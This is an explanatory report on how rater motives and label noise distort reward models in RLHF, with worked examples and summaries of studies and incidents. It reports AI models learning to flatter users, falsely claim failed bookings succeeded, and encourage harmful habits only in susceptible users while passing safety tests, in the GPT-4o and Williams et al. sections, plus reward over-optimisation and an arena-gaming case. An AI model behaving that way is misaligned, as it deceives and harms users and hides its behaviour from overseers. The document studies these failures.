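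### Judging for oneself or for the world

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI dataset of the same name, for which about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged answers to up to 20 prompts each. The prompts covered subjects on which people's values differ, such as universal basic income. For each prompt, participants flagged any of four answers they found unacceptable. They then ranked all four twice, first by their own values and preferences and then by what would be best for the world.

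Hitzig and colleagues focus on participants' criteria and give no overall figure for how much the two rankings differ. But the data are public, and one prompt shows how the rankings can differ. A user asked whether people should stop eating beef. Answer A weighed the environment, health, ethics and culture, and left the decision to the reader. Answer B put individual freedom above everything else. Answer C defended beef as part of many cultures' heritage, and Answer D said that people should definitely stop. Fourteen people judged these answers.

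| Basis of the ranking | A above B | B above A | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own preference | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Best for the world | 8 | 3 | 3 |

People preferred the two leading answers, A and B, about equally when judging for themselves, but clearly favored A when judging for the world. Excluding ties, A's share of preferences rose from 54% to 73%. In the Bradley-Terry model, that would raise A's score lead from about 0.15 to 0.98. One participant who rated A and B equal for the world explained that both ultimately valued personal choice.

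Most people's rankings barely changed, though. Eight of the 14 gave the same ranking twice, and four others only made or broke ties. The other two reversed at least one pair, and one of them put C first for themselves and last for the world. With so few people, the difference between the rows could easily be chance.

The design may also hide part of the effect. Participants always gave their own ranking first and could repeat it to save time, and one gave the same written reason word for word in both places. But seeing two separate boxes may have encouraged others to look for a difference. Randomly assigning each person only one of the questions would avoid both problems. The comparison would also be worth trying with jokes, since people might choose the rude rice answer for themselves and the plain one for everyone else.

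CoVal also collected reasons in a form that a developer can use. Participants rated six ready-made criteria for each prompt from −10 ("avoid this") to +10 ("do this") and could add their own. An answer then earned points for each criterion it met:

points = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

The fourth root gives popular criteria only a little more weight. If 16 people give a ready-made criterion an average rating of 5, it scores 5 × 2 = 10 points. Only its author rates a new criterion, so if one person adds "make the reader laugh" and rates it 10, it also scores 10 × 1 = 10 points. One enthusiast could therefore count as much as 16 moderately interested people. However, the researchers removed criteria that were too subjective to apply, which might include this one. They also made a shorter version with up to four highly rated criteria for each prompt.

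In a test of the scores, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. The answer with the higher score won a little over 60% of the comparisons, against 50% for guessing. The answers were different versions of the same popular original, so they were often about equally good. Still, the written criteria left much of people's behaviour unexplained. Some of the unexplained part comes from disagreement between raters or poor wording, and some may come from reasons that nobody thought to write down or wanted to admit.

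### Whose values end up in the labels?

Guidelines make raters more consistent partly by having them set their own views aside. A developer that tells raters to ignore jokes may be replacing their taste with its own and describing the result as human preference. This concern is hard to dismiss because raters who depend on the developer for work have little power to argue with the instructions.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper about disagreement between raters, compares building a preference dataset to running a survey. Choosing respondents too narrowly, or without explaining how, can bias the result. Pooling their labels loses information, because training may then reward a model as much for a decisive choice when the raters were divided as when they agreed. The paper therefore recommends publishing each rater's labels instead of only the average.

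But a developer who gives no instructions is still choosing to let whichever raters turn up decide what the labels mean, and outsiders can't tell what standard those raters used. Röttger and colleagues point out that written guidelines let people see the standard and challenge it. People can do so only if the developer publishes the guidelines, and a developer who consults nobody outside the majority may still write a rule that ignores everyone else.

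OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares CoVal participants' personal rankings with those of a language model told to apply the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. It reports that the rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The real agreement may be lower, because OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on data related to human preferences.

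OpenAI adopted some of the changes that participants' answers suggested, put off others and rejected the rest. It had a reasonable argument for not simply following the votes, because participants compared answers without weighing one principle against another. Someone who wanted fewer limits on erotica, for example, didn't have to consider what that might mean for children. But OpenAI made the final decisions, and it did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

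Another way to protect raters' views is to let minorities block answers they strongly oppose. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), who also use the CoVal data, propose such rules in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* Under one rule, a group can block an option if all its members disapprove of it and all prefer enough of the alternatives to it. The share of options they prefer must exceed 1 minus the group's share of the voters.

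The beef prompt shows how this would work if preferences come from participants' personal rankings and "unacceptable" counts as disapproval. Four of the 14 people found C unacceptable. To block it, they would all need to prefer more than 71% of the options to C, which means all three other answers. None of them ranked C last, so they can't block it. Nine people found D unacceptable, and eight of them ranked both A and B above it. A group of eight needs to prefer only 43% of the options to D, and two out of four is enough, so they can block D.

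The objection is stronger for values than for passing amusement. Developers ought to take seriously a rater's view that a chatbot should defend individual freedom, even if they write a different rule. But a rater who laughed at the rude rice answer may have no view about how chatbots should give food advice. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out whether raters have stable preferences before deciding how to represent their differences. Developers could start by asking the same rater about the joke again, when it is no longer a surprise.

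As a compromise, a developer can give raters firm rules for judging facts and safety, where a mistake may hurt someone, and ask open questions about tone, where it mostly wants to learn people's tastes. It can then publish both sets of instructions. Some cases will still be hard, such as dark humour about an illness, where the tone itself may hurt someone.

### One prompt, two instructions

The two instructions below are invented. Both apply to the prompt about how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and raters see the same plain and rude answers under each instruction.

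| Instruction | Label it should produce |
|---|---|
| "Judge for someone who has cooked rice in the fridge and may eat it. Choose the answer with the safer advice. If both are equally safe, choose the clearer one. Don't give credit for jokes." | The plain answer wins |
| "These are lines for a comedy character who gives terrible kitchen advice. Nobody will follow it. Choose the line that would make an adult audience laugh more." | The rude answer wins |

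Each label is correct for the question its rater was asked. A rater who picks the safer answer under the second instruction ignores that instruction just as much as a rater who picks the funnier answer under the first ignores theirs.

The first instruction doesn't settle which answer should win when two are equally safe and clear. Suppose a third answer gives the plain answer's advice in the same words and adds, "which may be longer than your last relationship." It is just as safe and arguably just as clear. If raters have to choose between the two, many will pick or reject the third answer because of the joke, so the developer should let them record a tie.

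It should also store the instruction with every label. If it collects equal numbers of labels under the two instructions and pools them without recording which instruction each rater was given, each rice answer wins half the time. The Bradley-Terry model would then give both answers the same score, even though the raters agreed completely under each instruction.

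## What a reward model learns when raters have mixed motives

A developer who pools labels from two instructions can record which instruction each rater saw, but nobody records raters' motives. Suppose every rater of the two rice answers is told to choose the safer advice, but some choose whichever answer is funnier. The reward model fits a single set of scores to all the labels together.

### The arithmetic of a mixture

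Let m be the share of labels that follow amusement. The chance that a label favours answer A is then

P(A chosen) = (1 − m) · P_quality + m · P_amusement

where P_quality is how often raters choose A when they judge quality, and P_amusement is how often they choose it when they vote for the funnier answer. Let A be the plain, accurate rice answer, and suppose that P_quality is 80% and P_amusement is 5%. The Bradley-Terry model converts the pooled share P into a score gap of ln(P / (1 − P)).

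| Labels | P(A chosen) | Score gap in favour of A |
|---|---|---|
| All follow quality | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 20% follow amusement | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 40% follow amusement | 0.50 | 0 |
| 40% are random guesses | 0.68 | 0.75 |

When raters base 40% of the labels on amusement, the reward model scores safe and dangerous advice equally, even though most labels come from raters judging quality. If that 40% were random guesses instead, the gap between the two scores would shrink by only about half, because guesses favor the safe advice 50% of the time and labels based on amusement favor it about 5% of the time.

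Amusement does more damage when the quality-minded raters are themselves divided. If they choose the accurate answer only 55% of the time, 20% amusement brings its share down to 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.45, and the funnier answer gets the higher score. Setting P to one half gives the share of amused labels at which the order reverses:

m = (P_quality − 0.5) / (P_quality − P_amusement)

The share of amusement-driven choices needed to reverse the order depends on how strongly quality-minded raters prefer A. If raters motivated by amusement still choose A 5% of the time (P_amusement), and quality-minded raters choose it 55% of the time, the order reverses when amusement drives 10% of choices. That threshold rises to 18% if quality-minded raters choose A 60% of the time, and to 50% if they choose it 95% of the time.

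When raters split 55 to 45, the two answers are often nearly equal in quality, and the reversal then does little harm. But raters also split when one answer is much better and they can't tell which. People who don't know how long rice keeps may divide almost evenly between the two answers. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement, so a few votes for jokes could do the most harm on difficult questions.

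### Why more labels don't help

Collecting more labels makes it less likely that the wrong answer wins by chance. Suppose a fifth of the labels in the near-tie are random guesses, so the accurate answer's true share is 54%. It would still lose in about 18% of samples of 100 labels, but in practically no samples of 10,000. With the larger sample, the score gap would still be slightly too small, at 0.16 instead of 0.20, but the order would be right.

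If that fifth follows amusement instead, the accurate answer's true share is 45%. In a sample of 100 labels, it would still win a majority by chance about 13% of the time. In a sample of 10,000, it would almost never win one, so collecting more labels only makes the wrong order more certain.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies the same formula to raters whose work has exhausted or upset them, and who may come to favour soothing answers. If this affects 20% of labels and makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose a given answer, that answer's share rises from 50% to 53% and the score gap moves by 0.12.

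They point out that averaging does not remove the shift, even if every rater works independently. Shared working conditions also make raters' labels more alike, so each label adds less information. In their example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters. This makes the shift harder to measure, but no larger. The paper has no data from raters, and its numbers are illustrations, as are the values of m above.

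A bias that raters share is not always worse than random noise. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a consistent shift in the calibration of ratings hardly changed a reward model's benchmark scores, while random labels did more damage. The shift probably did little harm because a rater who is strict with every answer still ranks the answers in the same order. A taste for jokes can change that order, because it raises the ratings only of answers that contain jokes.

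### From one pair to a whole dataset

Most pairs get only one label, so the reward model has to learn from what winning answers have in common across thousands of prompts. If raters favor jokes on light-hearted prompts, the model can learn to reward jokes on the rice question too, even if nobody ever voted for a joke about food safety.

A reward model can also exaggerate patterns in preference data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined features such as verbosity, jargon and vagueness. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with the choices of trained reward models, but at −0.12 with human choices.

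Some of a reward model's associations may not reflect any rater's opinion. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used ten open reward models to score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One model ranked "homosexuals" almost last. The researchers suspect that words for minority groups get low scores because they appear disproportionately in the unsafe answers that raters reject.

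Accuracy on test pairs, the usual measure of a reward model, can miss this kind of damage. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly swapped some of the labels in HH-RLHF before training. Swapping 10% lowered the reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 points, but the average score gap between better and worse answers shrank much faster. For a small model, the gap halved when about 16% of the labels were swapped, and for a larger one, when about 33% were.

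The effect of amusement could be even harder to notice, because a reward model that has learned to predict what amuses raters does better on test labels from the same raters.

Wu also found that reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores nearly destroyed the reward model's signal, while reversing the 30% with the widest gaps left most of it intact. This supports the concern about close pairs, although Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, which a minority of amused raters could not do.

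### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not available to the reward model. Its examples include a rater's identity, lapses in judgment, and private interpretations of the instructions, and amusement also fits the definition.

They prove that standard preference learning ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. In effect, an answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other answers in the pool. The resulting ranking can differ from what a majority wants. Suppose a third rice answer says, "Rice never dies. Save it for Christmas." The 60% of raters who care about safety rank the plain answer first, the two-week answer second and the Christmas answer last. The other 40% find the two-week answer funniest, the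 Christmas answer less funny and the plain one dull.

| Answer | Wins against plain | Wins against two weeks | Wins against Christmas | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Two weeks | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Christmas | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The two-week answer gets the highest score, although most raters prefer the plain one to it. Its easy wins over the Christmas answer raise its score, and without that answer in the pool it would score below the plain one. The scores therefore depend partly on which other answers the language model happened to write.

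Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also rewards insincere votes. If the safety-minded raters pretended to prefer the Christmas answer to the two-week one, the averages would become 60% for plain, 40% for two weeks and 50% for Christmas. The plain answer would rank first because they had voted for the most dangerous advice. A rater who votes to influence the model may therefore give false labels with good intentions.

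A comparison also doesn't record how much a rater cares about the choice. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. RLHF then trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, even though a minority of users badly need to know about it. A joke about rice could win in the same way if many raters found it slightly funny, even if it harmed the few who acted on the advice.

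The theorem assumes unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs and a reward model that can represent any set of scores, so real training follows it only roughly. According to the paper, hidden context is fairly harmless when it adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, because preference learning then generally ranks the answers by their average value to raters. Amusement doesn't meet this condition because it favours particular answers.

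### Scoring an answer with a range

A distributional reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number. In one version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the range is a normal curve with mean μ and spread σ, and

P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A second version divides the probability among a fixed list of scores. In both, a wide range suggests that something missing from the text led raters to value the answer very differently.

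The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF, leaving out whether each label came from the helpfulness or harmlessness task. They calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that the answers explain. With the normal curve, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, and 0.53 for both together. The method correctly detected that the combined labels mixed two standards.

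They also tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time, and one trained only on harmlessness did so 3.7% of the time. The table covers models trained on both sets of labels. The "cautious" models score each answer by the 1st percentile of its range of predicted scores instead of the middle.

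| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal curve | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal curve, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed list | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed list, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The ranges helped only when the researchers used them cautiously, ranking answers by the low end of each range instead of the mean. Suppose the rude rice answer has a mean score of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, while the plain one has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The rude answer has the higher mean, but at the 1st percentile, about 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, it scores −2.5 and the plain answer scores −0.2, so the plain answer ranks higher.

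A cautious model penalises anything that divides raters, including a harmless joke that only half of them enjoy. A wide range also doesn't show whether raters differed because of humour, politics or knowledge. Another serious limitation is that the method detects only disagreement. If nearly all the raters enjoy the same joke, the range will be narrow and the score high.

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) supports using ranges where raters disagree. Reward models that output a single score gave similar rewards whether raters agreed or not, while models that output a distribution of scores could identify the answers that divided raters.

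### How optimisation magnifies a small error

Because training magnifies gaps between scores, it also magnifies errors in them. In the earlier near-tie example, suppose the starting model writes both answers equally often and the drift penalty β is 0.2. The best policy then writes the accurate answer 73% of the time if every label follows quality, but only 27% of the time if a fifth follow amusement. This 46-point drop results from a 10-point change in the votes.

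Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of how optimisation exploits a reward model's errors. (This is not the Gao who studied Reddit replies.) Human labels cost too much for the experiment, so a large "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 pairs instead. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised answers against them, and checked the results with the gold model.

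The gold score rose at first and then fell, even while the small model's score kept climbing. This is called over-optimisation. The gain in gold score fitted these formulas:

gain = d · (a − b · d), when the policy writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score

gain = d · (a − b · log d), under reinforcement learning

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the answers have moved from the starting model's, and a and b depend on the reward model. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the first formula peaks at a gain of 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 1,400 answers. At d = 5 the gain is back to zero.

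In these experiments, penalising the policy for drifting from the starting model worked like stopping training early. The penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that over-optimisation also occurs in methods that skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preference labels.

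Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of data limits the gain. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and smaller reward models learned from up to 300,000 of its labels on prompts from the arena. The best achievable gain grew roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of labels and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. If the gain followed √log M exactly, going from 1,000 labels to a million would raise it by only about 41%. Allowing more drift than the data can support risks over-optimisation.

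The trend held when noise changed 33.6% of the labels. That is reassuring about random error, but the noise did not favor any particular kind of answer. Aouad and colleagues have also not yet tested the law with human preferences or by training a policy.

In both studies, the small models' errors came from limited data, limited size or random noise, and more data reduced them. If raters shared a taste for jokes, the reward model would learn the wrong target even with unlimited data. The scaling laws therefore show how optimisation can exploit errors, but can't be used to estimate the harm from raters' amusement.

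In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study a bias that comes from raters. They show that gentle optimisation makes a trait more common if, among the answers the starting model writes, those with the trait score higher on average. When the Bradley-Terry model fits the votes, this depends on the average log-odds that the answer with the trait wins, ln(P / (1 − P)), not on how many pairs it wins.

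Strong dislike of jokes on a few pairs can therefore outweigh mild liking on many. Suppose joking answers win 55% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten, and only 5% in the tenth. The average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.94 = −0.11, so gentle optimisation would make jokes rarer. Stronger optimisation depends more on the highest-scoring answers, so a few very popular jokes could make joking more common instead. If the starting model never jokes, there are no jokes for training to amplify.

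The researchers tested the theory on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, public reward models gave higher average scores to answers that agreed with the user than to answers that corrected them. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made agreement more common on these prompts and rarer on the others. The same mathematics applies to jokes, but the experiments measured only sycophancy.

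### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Several methods change the training loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction) so that incorrect labels do less harm. Many build on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), one of the methods that train the policy directly on preference labels. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes that a known share of the labels, ε, is wrong at random. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives its loss as

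[(1 − ε) · loss(label as given) − ε · loss(label reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

With enough data, this amounts to replacing the observed share P with (P − ε) / (1 − 2ε). If one label in ten is wrong by accident and the plain rice answer gets 82% of the votes, the correction gives (0.82 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 90%, the true share. At ε = 0.5 the formula divides by zero, because the labels then contain no information.

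This method requires only the raters' error rate, but it assumes that errors are equally likely in either direction. Suppose a fifth of the labels follow amusement and the developer sets ε to 0.2. In the first rice example, the correction raises the accurate answer's share from 65% to 75%, close to the correct 80%. In the near-tie, it lowers the share from 45% to 42%, further from the correct 55%. The correction moves every share away from one half, so it increases the lead of whichever answer is ahead, even if that answer is a joke.

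Most tests of these losses also use random errors. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), for example, randomly flipped 10% to 40% of the labels in a test with images of digits. Even with random errors, *CompassDPO* (2026) reports that two robust versions of DPO slowed the damage but still got noticeably worse at higher error rates.

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, ran a test closer to the problem of humour. They flipped labels according to answer length, which created a false preference for short answers. When they flipped 20% or more of the labels, Dr.DPO, a method designed for noisy labels, did worse than ordinary DPO. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation: Dr.DPO gives more weight to pairs that look easy, so it can strengthen the false signal if those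 pairs have the wrong labels.

During training, Cho and colleagues' method makes a small change to the model that weakens its preferences on a batch of pairs, then gives less weight to the pairs whose preferences weaken most. It doesn't estimate an error rate, and it continued to outperform the other methods under the length bias. But a popular joke may produce a very stable preference, which the method would have no basis for giving less weight.

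A loss can also let the chance of a wrong label depend on the answers, as in *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025). A model trained with such a loss could in principle learn that labels are less reliable when one answer contains a joke. But the developer would need some labels with known motives to tell whether a rater ignored the instructions or thought the joking answer was better.

### Separate scores for raters, qualities and humour

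A reward model can learn each rater's preferences separately instead of averaging them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe earlier work that does this, including "jury learning", which keeps dissenting raters' views, and models of individual annotators that sometimes outperformed a majority vote on subjective tasks. *Modeling Preferences* (2023) uses judges' rankings and ratings to estimate how many groups of judges there are and what each group prefers. The developer could then train the policy on the preferences of the group that cares about quality.

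These methods need enough labels from each rater and a record of which labels came from the same person. In the first rice example, suppose the developer believes that one rater in five always votes for amusement. After a rater votes for the joke once, the chance that they belong to this group rises from 20% to 54%. After three such votes on similar pairs, it reaches 96%. A contracted worker can cast that many votes, but the average arena visitor votes too rarely, and seldom on pairs where a joke competes with a fact. A rater who is amused on some days and serious on others is also hard to place in any group.

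Raters may not report their motives reliably, even if asked with each vote. Wu had 50 people choose between chatbot answers and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, Wu presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. They didn't notice the swap in 91% of these cases, and many praised the answer they had rejected.

If raters have scored usefulness and humour on separate scales, a developer can instead train a reward model on each. The developer needs to know which question each label answers, but nothing about the rater's character. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that developers often can't tell which question a label answers, because raters may interpret the same instructions differently without anyone recording it. Separate reward models are therefore practical when a developer collects new data with separate questions, but of little use for old votes on which answer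 is "better".

For old votes, the developer could measure the humour in each answer and subtract it from the reward:

corrected reward = r(answer) − λ · humour(answer)

Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty of this form for agreement with false beliefs. Their λ is just large enough to stop training from making that agreement more common, and it changes the policy as little as possible. Applied to jokes, if every joking answer scored 0.8 higher than every plain one, λ would be 0.8. They didn't test their penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy.

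A humour penalty would need no information about the rater because, like Movva and colleagues' relabelling of refusals, it acts on a feature of the answers. But the developer has to decide which prompts it applies to, or a user who asks for a joke will get a dull one. The developer also needs a reliable measure of humour. If the measure misses sarcasm, for example, the policy can still get a high reward by being sarcastic.

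## What happened when models were trained on approval and playfulness

Most experiments on biased preference labels test the reward model but don't use it to train a language model. Between April 2025 and April 2026, three changes of style appeared in models the public could talk to. ChatGPT began to flatter its users, Meta entered a model in the arena that filled its answers with emoji, and ChatGPT later mentioned goblins far too often. These cases show what can get past a developer's checks, but the companies published few details of the training, so the causes are less certain than in an experiment.

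### ChatGPT's flattering update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to roll out an update to GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time. The new version praised people excessively, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave more detail about the training.

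ChatGPT's training combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

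An invented example shows how harmless-looking changes can add up. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings count half as much as the main signal, the honest answer still wins, by 1.10 to 1.05. If a second change, perhaps to memory, then adds 0.1 to the flattering answer, the flattering answer wins by 1.15 to 1.10. With the second change alone, the honest answer would have won by 1.0 to 0.7.

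OpenAI's automated tests before the launch generally looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers, who chat with each new model to get a feel for it, reported that its behaviour seemed slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI also ran an A/B test in which a small number of users got the new model, and they seemed to like it. The company gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' concerns and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

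The A/B test was a poor check for this problem. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies shown side by side, and how much people use the product. The update had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, so a model that had learned to please people too much would be expected to do well.

On the night of Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to test for sycophancy before future launches. It also said that concerns about a model's behaviour would be able to block a launch even when the A/B results were good.

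This is fairly strong evidence that casual approval can help make a widely used chatbot worse, because OpenAI, which trained the model, identified the signal. But OpenAI wrote only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the change, and it reported no comparison with a model trained without the thumbs ratings, so the two explanations don't show how much of the flattery came from those ratings.

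It is even harder to tell from the thumbs ratings why people gave them. A user may have enjoyed the praise, believed it, or approved a useful answer that happened to include praise. As with the hearts in Meta's chatbot, the error was in how the company interpreted the feedback. The case also concerns agreement and flattery, and neither explanation mentions jokes or provocation.

### A controlled test with simulated users

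Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the effects of this kind of training in a setting where the cause was known. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated the model's replies from 1 to 10.

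In each round of training, the researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They updated the model with KTO, the method Liu and colleagues used on praise and complaints, then collected new conversations with the updated model. They had about 128,000 opening situations across 28 scenarios of four kinds.

| Kind of conversation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
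|---|---|---|
| A user confides a temptation, such as gambling | Support for giving in to it | Encourage it |
| A user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the failure | Claim that the booking had worked, or change the subject |
| A user is unsure about a risky step, such as starting to smoke | A chat in which they took the step and enjoyed it | Leave out the risks |
| A user asks a political question | Agreement | Agree even with extreme views |

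The model behaved well in almost all these situations before training, but the harmful replies appeared within a few rounds. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

Not all real users would reward such replies, so Williams and colleagues repeated the first kind of conversation with a mix of users, only some of whom were susceptible, meaning they gave positive feedback for encouragement to do harm. The model saw a short profile of each user, which described the susceptible ones as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage those users' bad habits while giving everyone else sensible advice.

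In a hypothetical example, encouraging a bad habit gains one point of reward from each susceptible user, who make up 2% of the total, and loses one from each other user. Encouraging it in everyone changes the average reward by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, so training would discourage it. Encouraging it only in the 2% raises the average by 0.02. A group this small is therefore enough if the policy can recognise its members, whereas raters who vote for jokes have to shift a pooled score.

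In one variant, half the users were susceptible, and the only clue in their profiles was that they liked red while the others liked blue. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had from the original profiles. The researchers suggest that the mention of gullibility in those profiles had made the model more careful.

In another variant, both groups of users began with identical messages, so the model had to infer a user's group from the rest of the conversation. After training, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users. Its targeting was far from perfect, as it also behaved harmfully in 20% of conversations with the other users, who had never rewarded such behaviour.

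Ordinary safety tests revealed little of this behavior. The trained models' scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change, and any difference disappeared when 2% of users were susceptible. Adding HH-RLHF or another safety dataset to the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, even when such data made up as much as three quarters of the total.

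The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking scenarios, however, the trained model stopped lying about tickets and started talking users out of buying them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. GPT-4o-mini had more trouble recognising this as harmful.

The study gives good evidence about the mechanism but none about how common the motives are, because the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. They acknowledge that some of the situations are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. They argue that it is enough if a small minority of real users give this kind of feedback, for reasons such as liking validation, being short-sighted or deliberately trying to teach the model bad behaviour. They don't list amusement, but a user who always rewards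 insults could affect training in a similar way.

That might not be a fault, since a chatbot that is rude only to people who enjoy rudeness could simply be well personalised. Williams and colleagues point out that personalisation gone wrong can look just like a hidden behaviour triggered by certain cues. Joking would become a problem when someone who likes being insulted asks how long their rice will keep and gets the two-week answer. Other users, and probably the developer's testers, would see a polite and accurate chatbot.

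Contracted raters are less exposed to this kind of targeting. A model usually has no information about the worker who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. HH-RLHF is an exception because its workers chatted with the model and could reveal some of their tastes.

### Llama 4 Maverick in the arena

Meta released its Llama 4 models in early April 2025. A version of one, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, ranked second in the arena behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, people who tried the official release soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers of the arena version.

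LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 battles involving the experimental version. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the version's answers in these battles as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta had partly disclosed this in its launch announcement, which Willison also quotes, by crediting the arena score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version".

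LMArena then added the released version, which was in 32nd place by 12 April. The experimental version had ranked second, but the gap may not be due to style alone, because the two models may also have differed in competence. The experimental version's drop under style control, which adjusts the ranking for length and formatting, is a better measure of the effect of style. When The Decoder looked at the adjusted ranking, that version fell from second place to fifth.

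Length and formatting therefore explain part of its success. The correction at that time did not cover emotional tone, so warmth, emoji or jokes may explain some of the rest. Ranks also exaggerate small differences. The Decoder notes that neighbouring models' scores were often very close, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above the widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Meta's replies didn't make clear how it had made the experimental version. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that the company described it as optimised for chat and said it was trying out all sorts of versions. The arena's rules did not expressly forbid customised entries. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test sets and attributed the released models' uneven quality to early technical problems at the services running them, but neither point explains the experimental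 version's use of emoji.

In January 2026, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His account supports LMArena's complaint, but it doesn't show whether Meta trained the arena version on human votes.

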